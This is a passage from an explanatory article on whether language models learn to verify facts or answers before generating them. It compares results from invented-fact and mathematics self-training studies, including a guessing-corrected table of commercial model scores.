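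However, a model can get half of its true-or-false verdicts right by guessing, while a guess at a basketball score will almost always be wrong. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest, it should get about k of the answers and k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 of the verdicts right. The last column of the table applies this formula to the models' average scores.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct verdicts | Verdicts expected from knowledge and guessing |
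|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The predictions are within two points of the results except for GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than guessing. The paper reports that the gap is wider in smaller models, but guessing alone would produce that pattern, because a model that knows fewer facts has to guess more verdicts. The paper defines a correction for guessing but doesn't apply it to these gaps.

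The averages can still hide a real difference on some facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. The formula predicts 75% correct verdicts at that rate, but about 84% were correct. The false scores differed from the real ones by up to ten points, so a rough memory of the game may sometimes have been enough to reject them. The invented facts are better evidence that verification comes first, because verdicts rose well above chance while correct answers were still close to zero.

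The commercial models also confused old and new answers, though less strongly. The researchers asked which song held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart. The odds of correctly rejecting a wrong song were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash when the song had held that position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. But the models also confused songs from later weeks with the right one, so part of the effect may be ordinary confusion about dates.

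### Why facts and mathematics may develop in different orders

Recalling a fact requires the model to select one name from a huge number of possibilities, while recognising it may require only a weak association between the name and the question. The first few training sentences could make the right cure more familiar than a wrong one but still too improbable for the model to produce. More exposure would then strengthen the association enough for recall.

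*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the usual argument that checking a chain of mathematical deductions is easier than producing one. This advantage depends on having a complete chain whose steps are easy to check. If the model sees only a final answer, or if the solution skips steps, checking may be as hard as solving. A weak association is of little use in these cases, because a wrong answer from a capable generator can look just as familiar as the right one.

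Extra reasoning also helps more when a model can redo a calculation than when it has forgotten a fact, such as a basketball score. Longer reasoning greatly improved the code verifiers in *Aletheia*, but in *The Future of Facts* it hardly changed how often the commercial models gave correct answers. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%), so it had mostly become more willing to agree.

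The training methods may explain the opposite results as much as the subject matter does. The models that learned invented facts did so by reading statements, with no direct practice at answering or checking. Chen and colleagues rewarded one skill and measured the effect on the other. A model rewarded only for correct answers will probably improve first at answering, even if verification would have been easier to learn.

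A model trained against an answer key can become a better solver without being able to check its own work, but one that learns from its own verdicts must be better at verification than generation from the start. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) gives a mathematical account of training on a model's own verdicts, in which the gap between the two abilities drives improvement, mainly in solving, and progress slows as the gap shrinks.

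The models in the two studies also started with different levels of ability. The invented facts were new to the model, so the researchers could see whether generation or verification appeared first. The Qwen models could already solve and judge many mathematics problems, so their results show only which ability improved further. Researchers could separate the effect of the subject from that of the training method by having a model read worked solutions that use a newly invented mathematical operation, then testing both abilities after each pass. They could also reward a model for answering questions about invented facts and see whether verification still improves first.
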